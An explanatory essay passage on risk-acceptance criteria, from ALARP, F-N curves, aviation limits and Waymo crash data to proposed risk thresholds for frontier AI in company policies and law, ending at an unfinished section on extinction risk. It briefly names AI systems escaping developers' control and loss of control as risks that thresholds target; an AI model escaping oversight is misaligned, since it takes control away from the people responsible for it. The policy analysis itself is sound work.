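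In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith explained what that meant. The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave the risk alone only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate. This differs from an ordinary cost-benefit test, under which a company could refuse any measure that cost slightly more than it was worth. If C is the cost of a measure, B is the value of the harm it prevents and g is the highest ratio of cost to benefit that isn't "gross", the company must adopt the measure unless

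C > g × B.

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) expects a safety measure to be adopted unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE has no fixed formula for g, the ratio of cost to benefit above which the cost counts as grossly disproportionate. Its nuclear inspectors start from a ratio of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

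Suppose 200 workers each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per year, and a new alarm would halve that risk for 20 years. On average it would prevent 0.2 deaths. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £400,000 (ignoring discounting). The alarm would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test if it cost £1 million, but with a factor of 3 the company would have to buy it at any price up to £1.2 million.

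Companies seldom have to do this arithmetic. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that inspectors usually compare a company's precautions with established good practice. A new technology may have no established good practice, in which case the company has to follow whatever practice is relevant and ask what more it could do. The guidance also says that "ALARP does not represent zero risk", and it lists the belief that ALARP will prevent all accidents as a fallacy.

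Because ALARP depends on what else the operator could do, a failure rate alone can't show that a system meets it. Two factories could have the same accident rate while only one was breaking the law, because that factory could have cheaply halved its rate.

### Risks too small to worry about

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) calls a risk "broadly acceptable" if it gives a person less than about a one-in-a-million chance of dying per year. It argues that people already face about a 1 in 100 chance of dying per year, averaged over a lifetime, so an extra one in a million increases this by only a ten-thousandth. HSE doesn't usually ask for more precautions at that level, but the law still requires any that are reasonably practicable.

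A floor like this can exclude risks that cause many deaths. An activity that exposed 60 million people to a one-in-a-million annual risk of death would kill about 60 of them a year. A person exposed to 1,000 such activities would face a total annual risk of about 1 in 1,000, the most that HSE tolerates for a worker. The floor is reasonable for deciding how inspectors should spend their time, but it doesn't show that deaths from risks below it are unimportant.

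A low average can also hide a high risk to some people. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Britain each year, which is below the floor. HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants, many of them young, at much greater risk.

Sometimes the public wants a higher standard of safety than the death rate alone would suggest. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began licensing companies that run adventure activities for young people. The government had found that deaths were historically rare, and it normally reserved licensing for things like explosives and nuclear plants. But people still expected a very high standard of care from anyone who took children canoeing.

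### Accidents that kill many people at once

A factory that kills one neighbour every year and one that kills 100 neighbours once a century can pose the same risk to each neighbour, so limits on individual risk don't distinguish between them. Primatech's *Understanding Risk Tolerance Criteria* therefore separates individual risk, which shows whether anyone bears an unfair share, from the risk to a group. Regulators often limit group risk with F-N curves, the tool Yao borrowed, which plot the yearly frequency (F) of accidents that kill at least N people.

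HSE's limit is one point on such a curve. HSE regards an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. The number comes from a group of installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and ministers decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. HSE warns that the figure may not suit other hazards, such as burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums.

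To extend the limit to other numbers of deaths, a regulator has to choose how steeply it falls:

F(N) = F(50) × (50/N)^a.

If a is 1, the frequency limit falls tenfold when the number of deaths rises tenfold, so accidents that kill 500 or more people may happen at most once in 50,000 years. If a is 2, the limit falls a hundredfold, to once in 500,000 years. Dutch guidance for hazardous sites sets a to 2, with a limit of 1 in 100,000 per year for accidents that kill ten or more people and 1 in 10 million per year for those that kill 100 or more.

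A slope of 1 seems to treat every death equally, because it permits accidents that kill between 100 and 1,000 people to cause as many deaths per year, on average, as those that kill between 10 and 100. A slope of 2 permits the larger accidents to cause only a tenth as many. One reason to prefer the steeper slope is that a large accident can overwhelm hospitals or destroy a whole community, and a count of deaths leaves out that damage. Another is that estimates for very rare accidents are less reliable, so a regulator may want a larger margin.

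The argument against a steep slope is that it gives a death more weight when it happens in a large accident. Money spent preventing one expected death in a huge accident might have prevented several in small ones. Someone who thinks that only the number of deaths matters should therefore be suspicious of steep curves, unless large accidents do enough extra damage to justify them.

### One in a billion

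Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures goes back to Concorde. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, explains how British officials arrived at it in the 1960s:

1. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight-hours.
2. They estimated that 10% of these came from the aircraft's systems, which gave one in 10 million.
3. Adding up every possible failure to check it against this total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share.

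The resulting limit was one in a billion per flight-hour for each condition. In *AMJ 25.1309*, European regulators described the figure of 100 conditions as an arbitrary assumption. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, they now plan to apply the same limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas. However, the number of ways an air taxi can crash may be quite different.

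Less serious failures get looser limits. A "hazardous" failure, which might kill a few people on board, is allowed about once in 10 million flight-hours, and a "major" one, which might injure some, about once in 100,000. The top category, "catastrophic", covers any failure that kills at least two people and usually destroys the aircraft, so the scale, unlike an F-N curve, sets the same limit for two deaths as for 300.

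With narrow exceptions, the rule also forbids designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer thinks that failure is. A calculated rate of one in a billion isn't enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen. These requirements make sense because nobody can fly a new design for billions of hours before approving it, so the calculation could easily be wrong.

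### Comparing limits with different units

Limits from different industries are hard to compare because they cover different events and count them over different amounts of exposure. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety controls, grades functions such as closing a valve when pressure gets too high. Its strictest grade, level 4, has one limit for functions in constant use and another for those needed only occasionally.

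| Where | What the limit covers | Highest rate | Counted over |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airliners | Each catastrophic failure condition | About 1 in a billion | Flight-hour |
| IEC 61508 level 4, constant use | A dangerous failure of the function | 1 in 100 million | Hour |
| IEC 61508 level 4, occasional use | The function doesn't respond when needed | 1 in 10,000 | Demand |
| US nuclear power | A reactor accident promptly kills a given person living nearby | 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents, or about 1 in 2 million | Year |
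| European homes and offices | A structural part fails | About 1 in 14,000 | 50 years |
| British workplaces | A given worker dies | 1 in 1,000 | Year |

The aviation limit applies per hour to each failure condition, while the limit for British workers applies per year, so the millionfold difference between the two figures overstates how much stricter the aviation limit is. Suppose a pilot flies 800 hours a year in an aircraft with 100 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at its limit. The combined rate is one in 10 million per hour, so the pilot's risk of a catastrophe is about 1 in 12,500 per year. The limit for workers is 12.5 times higher than that, but the pilot's risk is still slightly higher than the risk British farm, forestry and fishery workers (excluding sea fishing) faced in 1999/2000.

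The two limits for IEC 61508 level 4 differ by a factor of 10,000, but they allow nearly the same failure rate over time if the function under the per-demand limit is needed once a year. At one failure per 10,000 demands, that function fails about once in 10,000 years. A function that runs constantly and fails once in 100 million hours fails about once in 11,400 years.

The US nuclear goal is set as a percentage of other risks, so it becomes looser if Americans start having more accidents at home or on the road, even if reactors haven't changed. The figure of 1 in 2 million is based on accident rates from the 1980s.

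### Targets, results and who decides

An industry's actual death rate can be higher or lower than its risk target. British workplaces are far safer than HSE's limit requires, and the FAA states that its probabilities aren't "accident-rate goals or expectations". *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues) argues that industry often gets HSE's targets wrong. HSE calls them guidelines for people to interpret with common sense.

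Some of these figures are never checked against experience. The building limit in the table accounts for the loads a structure might face and the strength it should have, but not for human error. If a builder leaves out half the steel, a collapse can become far more likely while the official probability stays the same. The figure helps make designs consistent with each other, but it is a poor estimate of how often buildings collapse.

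It also matters who accepts the risk. At Canvey Island, ministers judged the danger tolerable, but the residents were the ones exposed to it. Elected ministers have a better claim to decide than the companies that profit, but a majority can still vote to put a chemical plant near people outside that majority. Separate limits for vulnerable people partly address this problem. Koessler and colleagues cite American oil and gas facilities, which have to meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, where people can't easily evacuate.

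### Driverless cars

Driverless cars seem to offer a simpler test, because regulators can compare them with the human drivers they replace. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, publishes crash rates for the 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver through June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
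| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, and human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault and adjusts for where in each city the cars drove. In September 2026, Waymo announced that at least 841 people had avoided injury. That figure depends on an estimate of how many injuries would have occurred with human drivers, but the gap is so wide that only a large error in the estimate would reverse the result.

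Waymo hasn't yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone. Analysts also note that its cars are restricted to urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The human figures exclude freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. So there is strong evidence that Waymo is safer than human drivers on city streets in Phoenix, but not enough to determine how safe it would be on a Minnesota freeway in winter.

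The average for human drivers includes drunk people and people looking at their phones. A car could beat that average and still be worse than a sober, attentive driver, so Waymo also tests its software in simulations against a model of such a driver. An overall average also obscures differences between types of crash. Waymo's cars have 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

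Waymo decides before each release whether its cars are safe enough, and it doesn't treat the comparison as proof that they are. It bases the decision on a safety case meant to show "absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase from the car industry's safety standards. Under those standards, a risk is unreasonable if society's moral standards make it unacceptable in the circumstances. The definition contains no number, so each company has to set and defend its own criteria.

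The two tests can give different results. Suppose a driverless car has 80% fewer crashes than people do, but sometimes ignores a worker directing traffic around roadworks, and its engineers could fix this in a week. The car is safer than human drivers on average, but leaving the fault in place would be an unreasonable risk because it is so easy to fix, and would fail ALARP for the same reason. The average also includes years of driving on older software, so it can't rule out a dangerous new fault in the next update.

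A driverless car that is slightly worse than the average driver might also pass a reasonable safety test. In a village with no ambulance driver, a driverless ambulance could save lives even if it crashed a little more often than the average driver, because the alternative is no ambulance. Robotaxis should be compared with whatever their passengers would have used otherwise. A ride that replaces a train journey probably adds risk. Robotaxis also drive some miles empty, but at Waymo's current crash rates, replacing every mile driven by a person with two robotaxi miles would still cut injury crashes by about 64%.

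Pedestrians never agreed to share the road with driverless cars, and HSE's stricter limit for the public suggests that they deserve extra protection. So far they have also benefited from these cars. Waymo had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had about 93. But driverless cars may injure people whom human drivers would not have hit, and the lower total does not help those people.

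Waiting for safer self-driving cars can also lead to deaths. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. In a country with 40,000 road deaths a year, cars that were 10% safer and drove a tenth of the miles would save about 400 lives a year, so a ten-year delay would lead to about 4,000 more deaths. The argument is weaker if early crashes turn the public against the technology, or if a short delay would fix a known fault.

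## Risk limits proposed for advanced AI

Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers because people crash often enough for researchers to measure the rate. Nobody has comparable figures for biological attacks planned with AI's help, or for AI systems that escape their developers' control. Most limits that companies and governments have written for advanced AI set no acceptable rate and instead restrict something easier to observe.

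At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Each company could define its thresholds by a model's capabilities, its safeguards, its deployment setting, or an estimate of risk.

### What each kind of limit leaves open

| The limit restricts | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
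| Probability of a harm | At most a 1% chance per year of $500 million in damage | Whether anyone can estimate the probability |
| Size of a harm | No model that could cause $1 billion in damage | How likely the damage has to be |
| Capability | Extra precautions once a model can carry out a simulated cyberattack | How often people would misuse the capability, and with what results |
| Safeguards | A filter that blocks 99% of harmful requests | How many harmful requests people will make |

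Only the limit on probability gives a value for τ, the highest acceptable rate. Read literally, the limit on size allows a 90% chance of $900 million in damage but forbids a one-in-a-trillion chance of $2 billion. A model that can carry out a cyberattack poses little risk on one locked-down computer, but much more if anyone can download it. A filter that misses 1% of harmful requests lets through ten if people make 1,000 and 10,000 if they make a million.

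Limits on size, capability and safeguards can still be useful, partly because some of them are much easier to check. But somebody has to show that these limits keep the probability of harm low enough.

Regulators also use limits on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Koessler and colleagues recommend using compute only to select models for closer examination, because compute is a rough proxy for capability, which is an imperfect proxy for risk.

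### From a risk limit to a capability limit

Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in stating the acceptable risk directly. A risk threshold concerns the harm itself, so it can't restrict a harmless capability by mistake. It can use the same unit for cyberattacks and biological weapons, which helps companies spend their safety budgets consistently. A company that sets the threshold in advance will find it harder to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. Regulators who set only the threshold leave companies free to find cheaper or better safeguards.

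Their main argument against such limits is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and knowledge is divided, since companies know what their models can do while governments know more about terrorists. A general-purpose technology also has far more consequences than its developer can foresee or fairly be held responsible for. Companies have an incentive to produce low estimates. Setting a limit also requires deciding how much a life is worth and how cautious to be under uncertainty, and people disagree about both.

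They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. For now, risk thresholds would mainly be used to set capability thresholds, in three steps: choosing the acceptable risk of a harm, modeling how AI could lead to it, and finding the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit.

Suppose 20 groups a year try to black out a city, and each has a 0.1% chance of success without AI. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 2% a year. If the risk threshold allows AI to add one percentage point to that, a model that all 20 groups can use may raise each group's chance to at most 0.15%. The capability threshold should then be the test score at which experts expect that increase.

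If safeguards keep the model away from 18 of the groups, it can raise the chances of the other two to 0.6% and stay within the same limit. But if AI leads another 20 groups to try, they add about two percentage points to the risk even if the model doesn't improve anybody's chances, and a test of the model's capabilities would not detect that increase.

How strict a risk limit is also depends on what it covers. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards of a rocket launch, then replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The old limits added up to 90 in a million, so the total allowed risk rose only slightly, even though the new number is more than three times as large. For AI, it matters whether a limit applies to a model, a company or the whole industry. If ten companies each run an independent 1% risk of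 causing the same catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them causes it is about 9.6%.

Koessler and colleagues generally prefer to count the risk that AI adds to an existing danger. But they point out that it is unclear what baseline to compare a new model with. If companies can include their competitors' expected models in the baseline, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

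### Fixing the safeguards

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) includes safeguards in the risk calculation. A developer first sets a risk tolerance, preferably as a probability and a severity per unit of time. It then chooses an indicator of risk, such as a score on a test of hacking skill, and an indicator of control, such as how well it protects the model from theft. Setting any two of the three determines the third, so a given tolerance and hacking score determine the minimum level of protection.

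In their example, which they call fictional, a model scoring 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, would need "security level 3" protection against theft to keep the risk of more than $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. (The paper has "below $500M", presumably a slip.) If the developer couldn't provide that protection, it would have to stop development until it could.

Campos and colleagues acknowledge that linking a test score to a probability of damage is still difficult. They suggest asking expert panels which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of success by, say, ten percentage points. The answer would connect the test score to real-world risk, though it would still be a judgment.

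The example also shows how quickly a capability limit can become outdated. By July 2026 the best models scored about 93% on Cybench, too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. The tolerance of 1% a year does not need updating for this reason, although society might want to change it for others.

Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratic process, and developers should publish their own until then. They also give the example of a 10% limit on the yearly chance that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. If the risk stayed at that limit, the chance of at least one such attack in a decade would be about 65%. Many people would probably object to that much risk, which is a good reason to publish the limit.

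### What experts wanted from thresholds

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted limits to cover deception, manipulation, toxic content, discrimination and economic disruption as well as weapons and cyberattacks. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, they worry that limits on spectacular capabilities neglect harms that build up gradually. For example, a hiring program that unfairly rejects one applicant in 50 might never cause a catastrophe, but it would wrong 200,000 people if it screened ten million.

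They recommend leaving a margin of safety for errors in the estimates, comparing each model with a suitable base case, and involving many kinds of people in setting the limits. They want "good, not perfect" thresholds soon, and would err on the side of safety where data is scarce. They don't offer definitive probabilities, and they warn that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may span a very broad range instead of giving a clear threshold.

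A margin of safety can be simple to apply once there is a numerical risk limit. If the limit is 1% a year and the developer's risk estimate could be too low by a factor of ten, the developer should stop when its estimate reaches 0.1%. Without both a limit and an idea of the likely error, nobody can tell whether a margin is adequate.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 experts. Researchers at Oxford, the OECD and elsewhere sent the survey to 379 people in the autumn of 2024. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though many skipped some.

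| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within thresholds | 1.44 |
| Reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions | 1.22 |
| Thresholds should be at least partly quantitative | 0.62 |
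| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts were much more certain that outsiders should be able to check a threshold than that it should contain numbers. Nearly a third were neutral on numbers. The average response was exactly zero on whether crossing a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment. The experts agreed (average 1.49) that a company should further examine a system that crosses one before deploying it.

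People in the private sector were less keen on deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds, with an average of −0.08 compared with 0.70 for everyone else. The survey didn't include a question on whether thresholds were a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues note that it may have implied that they were. The answers are two years old, so they predate most of the models and company policies discussed below.

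### Thresholds from expected harm

In July 2026, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to turn the companies' different limits into common minimum standards. For misuse, they start from expected harm, the average harm per year:

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success.

For example, they assume 80 million attempts a year to steal passwords by phishing, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of harm per success, which comes to $80 billion a year. They chose such figures for ten types of cybercrime so that the total would match an outside estimate of $500 billion a year, which has a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

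They then estimate that AI would add $67.9 billion a year in harm if anyone could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026. Their benchmark is $1 billion, a figure from California law. To stay below it, a company would have to cut the model's exposure to misuse to about 1.5% of its level under public access (1 ÷ 67.9 ≈ 0.015).

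The 1.5% figure is less precise than it looks. It becomes about 7.4% if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year and 0.74% if it costs $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues call their inputs illustrative and say that these shouldn't determine release decisions. Their estimate also leaves out AI's benefits to defenders. Even if defenders cancelled 75% of the added harm from phishing and other common attacks, about $30.7 billion would remain. The conclusion that unrestricted access would exceed the benchmark is therefore much more robust than the 1.5% figure.

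Another difficulty is that California's $1 billion figure refers to a single incident, while the model adds up the harm from a year of mostly small crimes. A hundred thousand thefts of $10,000 and a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster both have an expected harm of $1 billion, so a limit on expected harm treats them as equal. Someone who cares most about avoiding disasters needs a separate limit on the probability of a disaster.

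Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum standard for cyberattacks under which extra safeguards would apply once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network at all, given a fixed amount of computation. The standard doesn't use the dollar figures. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, completed the attack in two of ten runs, and Mythos Preview did so in six of ten. No model from before 2026 had done it.

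This makes a nonzero success rate the trigger. The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky run. But with the rule's statistical method, a single success is enough to put the lower end above zero. Ten runs can also miss the capability, since a model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing all of them.

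They couldn't set a similar standard for biological weapons. Sophisticated attacks are too rare to provide a record for checking estimates, and no existing test covers every stage of an attack, from planning to release.

Estimating harm was abandoned for AI that speeds up AI research, and the proposed limit is instead based on what the leading companies had already accepted in some form. Anthropic's policy mentions progress at double the normal rate, measured over a year, and OpenAI's mentions five times the 2024 rate for several months. Doubling the rate for a year yields 12 extra months of progress, as does a fivefold rate for three months. The proposed limit is five times the earlier trend for at least three months. By this measure, Anthropic's progress up to Mythos Preview was 2.66 times the trend, well below the limit.

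This common limit is more lenient than it looks. A company could progress at 2.66 times the trend for a whole year without reaching the limit, even though that pace would satisfy the first half of Anthropic's test. (The other half requires that automated research plausibly caused much of the acceleration.) The limit also doesn't set an acceptable chance of harm, even at five times the trend.

### What the companies have written

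Anterola and colleagues compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. None contained a numerical probability of harm.

The April 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. A higher threshold covers models that could help expert teams with weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. Anthropic decides in each model's safety report whether the model has crossed a threshold. In the report on Claude Opus 4.7, the company admitted that, on a literal reading, many existing models already gave the "significant help" described in the higher threshold. It said this reading did not capture the risks it had in mind and that it would probably revise the wording.

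OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, has "High" and "Critical" levels. A model reaches High for cyberattacks if, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, comes closest to a limit on risk, because it refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". It doesn't put a number on "severe", so people who agree on the expected harm could still disagree about whether a model had reached the threshold.

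These differences affected how the companies assessed two models in April 2026. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better on the simulated network attack, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold to apply to it. Anthropic had previously listed cyberattacks as a possible danger without settling on a threshold, and it dropped the category in February 2026. It still took the cautious step of restricting access to Mythos Preview, but outsiders had no published rule to check that decision against.

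A threshold also needs a stated consequence for crossing it. Schuett and colleagues found that in 2025 all three companies' frameworks included commitments to pause if they crossed a capability threshold and couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Its revised policy describes safety as "a collective action problem", since the total risk depends on several developers. Pausing alone may achieve little if a less careful rival carries on. But a company that decides what to do only after crossing a threshold can be talked out of pausing, which fixing a limit in advance was supposed to prevent.

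### What the law requires

The EU AI Act calls for safety measures in proportion to the severity and probability of the risks, but gives no number. Companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. According to Raman and colleagues, a December 2024 draft asked each company to state when it would stop because its safeguards couldn't keep risk "below an unacceptable level". The final Code, published in July 2025, has companies write and justify their own acceptance criteria, normally as measurable tiers of capability, and add a safety margin. The criteria may include risk estimates but don't have to. The EU's AI Office oversees compliance.

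California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. California can penalise developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, but not for missing a standard shared with other companies. Anthropic keeps its framework for complying with SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary, so California may find it hard to enforce a promise that appears only in that policy.

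Anthropic has also proposed federal rules. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes a framework that the company began promoting in June 2026. The framework would let governments block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

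TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes the procedure. Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department but possibly paid by the developer, would examine the company and its models. They would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report a danger of this size from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. To suspend the model, the department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend it.

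The missing probability matters more than the cutoff for size, which TechSpot mocks by joking that $999 million in damage and 49 deaths apparently aren't a problem. Any limit on size has an arbitrary cutoff. "Imminent" describes when a harm will happen, not how likely it is. A 30% chance of a catastrophe three years from now is a very significant risk but perhaps not an imminent one. Koessler and colleagues noted in 2024 that a biological weapon can take several years to develop, so a limit that counts only harm within 12 months would exclude it, and a judge who read "imminent" strictly could exclude it too.

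Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic’s draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that other safety advocates made the same complaint and that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

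Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft put existing ideas into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wants. Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that lawmakers treat a bill a company circulates as the company's request.

| Text | Main limit | Gives a probability? | Who sets the limit | Who checks |
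|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Capability | No | Anthropic | Mainly Anthropic |
| OpenAI's framework | Capability | No | OpenAI | Mainly OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Capability, with "severe" expected harm | No | Google DeepMind | Mainly Google DeepMind |
| EU Code of Practice | Usually capability | Optional | Each company | The company, overseen by the AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Size of harm | No | Lawmakers define catastrophe; companies set thresholds | The state checks that companies follow their own frameworks |
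| Anthropic's draft bill | Size of harm, if "imminent" | No | Congress | Registered evaluators, the Commerce Department and a judge |

### Should the limits contain numbers?

Critics of numerical limits are right that a determined company could produce a risk estimate that meets almost any of them. Estimates of catastrophic risk usually multiply the probabilities of several steps. If an attack needs five steps and each has a 20% chance of success, the attack has a 0.032% chance. An analyst who puts each step at 10% instead gets 0.001%. None of the five changes looks outrageous, but together they make the estimate 32 times smaller.

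Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate people estimate each step, including some from outside the company. Someone who sees only a fifth of the calculation has a harder time steering the answer towards a limit. Regulators could also make their own estimates. These precautions would help against deliberate tuning, but not much against an error that all the experts share, such as overlooking an easier way to carry out the attack.

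Capability limits are easier to test, but their results can still be borderline. Anthropic treated a doubling of people's scores on a biological planning task as a warning sign, and Claude Opus 4.5 raised scores by a factor of 1.97. The trial was small, and Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic gave no confidence interval, so the result may have been statistically indistinguishable from a doubling. OpenAI had a similar doubt about GPT-5 and treated the model as High capability without definitive evidence that it was.

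Anyone who applies words such as "significant", "severe" and "imminent" still has to decide how likely a harm must be before it counts, and outsiders can't see what they decided. Two companies could both promise to prevent "significant" risks while one accepted a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and the other accepted 5%, a difference that published numbers would reveal.

A government can set a risk limit without measuring any model, so the weakness of the estimates is a better reason to doubt a claim that a model meets the limit than to reject the limit itself. But the government needs to decide in advance how to treat uncertainty. If experts put the risk from a model between 0.05% and 5% a year, a company using the middle of the range may say that the model passes, while a regulator using the top will say that it fails.

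## What probability of human extinction could be acceptable

None of the three companies' policies gives a maximum acceptable probability for any harm, including human extinction. Physicists, philosophers and economists have suggested limits ranging from one in 10^22 per year to 97% for a single gamble. Most of the difference comes from what they compare extinction with and whose lives they count.

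### Igniting the atmosphere

Before the first atomic bomb test in July 1945, physicists at Los Alamos worried that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the air and end life on Earth. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, later discussed this with the novelist Pearl Buck. According to Buck's 1959 article, he had decided to call off the tests if the chance of catastrophe was above three in a million, and calculations put it slightly below that.

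Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced this number. The Los Alamos analysis gives convincing reasons why the reaction couldn't happen, but no probability. In 2000 Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, asked Hans Bethe about it, who had worked on the question at the time. Bethe thought Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, call the story apocryphal and give a different figure, three in 100,000.

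Someone can estimate a risk badly and still be sincere about how much risk they would accept. Kent infers that Compton did give the three-in-a-million figure that Buck reported, because he never corrected her and had every reason to. If so, Compton thought this was about the highest risk of ending the world worth accepting for the bomb. Buck's readers don't seem to have objected.

### Kent's limit

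Kent was writing about a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. In 1999 some people feared that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert all the matter around it until it consumed the planet. Two groups of physicists answered that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years, and the Moon still exists and stars aren't vanishing at any noticeable rate. From this they calculated upper bounds on the risk.

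One group put the chance of a quick catastrophe during the collider's planned ten years below one in 50 million, and added that running it for 500 million years would be safe. This was a mistake, because 500 million years contains 50 million ten-year periods. If the risk were as high as the bound allowed, the collider would have about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth over that time. The other group wrote that a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", and withdrew the remark after Kent complained.

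Kent stresses that these figures were upper bounds, not estimates. The physicists had good theoretical reasons to think the true risk was zero. But anyone who relies on the bound alone has to ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were that high.

Kent judges whether a risk is acceptable by multiplying the probability of catastrophe by the number of people it would kill. With six billion people alive, a one-in-50-million chance of killing everyone, the upper bound calculated for a physics experiment, comes to 120 expected deaths. Nobody would have authorised an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, so Kent concludes that nobody should have found the bound reassuring. The leader of the group that calculated the bound called this multiplication "absurd".

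A tiny risk to each person can add up to many deaths, as with HSE's one-in-a-million floor. Most people ignore a one-in-50-million risk to themselves, which is roughly an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack, but six billion people would have faced the collider's risk together. Kent adds that people are usually averse to risk and that losing N lives is at least N times as bad as losing one. On those assumptions, the risk is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths.

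Kent then derives a limit from British guidelines on radioactive waste, which he reads as ruling out a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people. The same number of expected deaths, spread over six billion people, gives

(5 × 10^−6) / (6 × 10^9) ≈ 10^−15 per year,

or one in a million billion. Kent thinks an acceptable risk should be well below even this.

The result depends heavily on the choice of radioactive waste, which regulators treat strictly. If HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 people fell in inverse proportion to the number of deaths, as on the gentler of the two F-N curves, it would allow a one-in-800-billion chance per year of killing eight billion people. That limit is more than a thousand times looser than Kent's.

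### Counting people who don't exist yet

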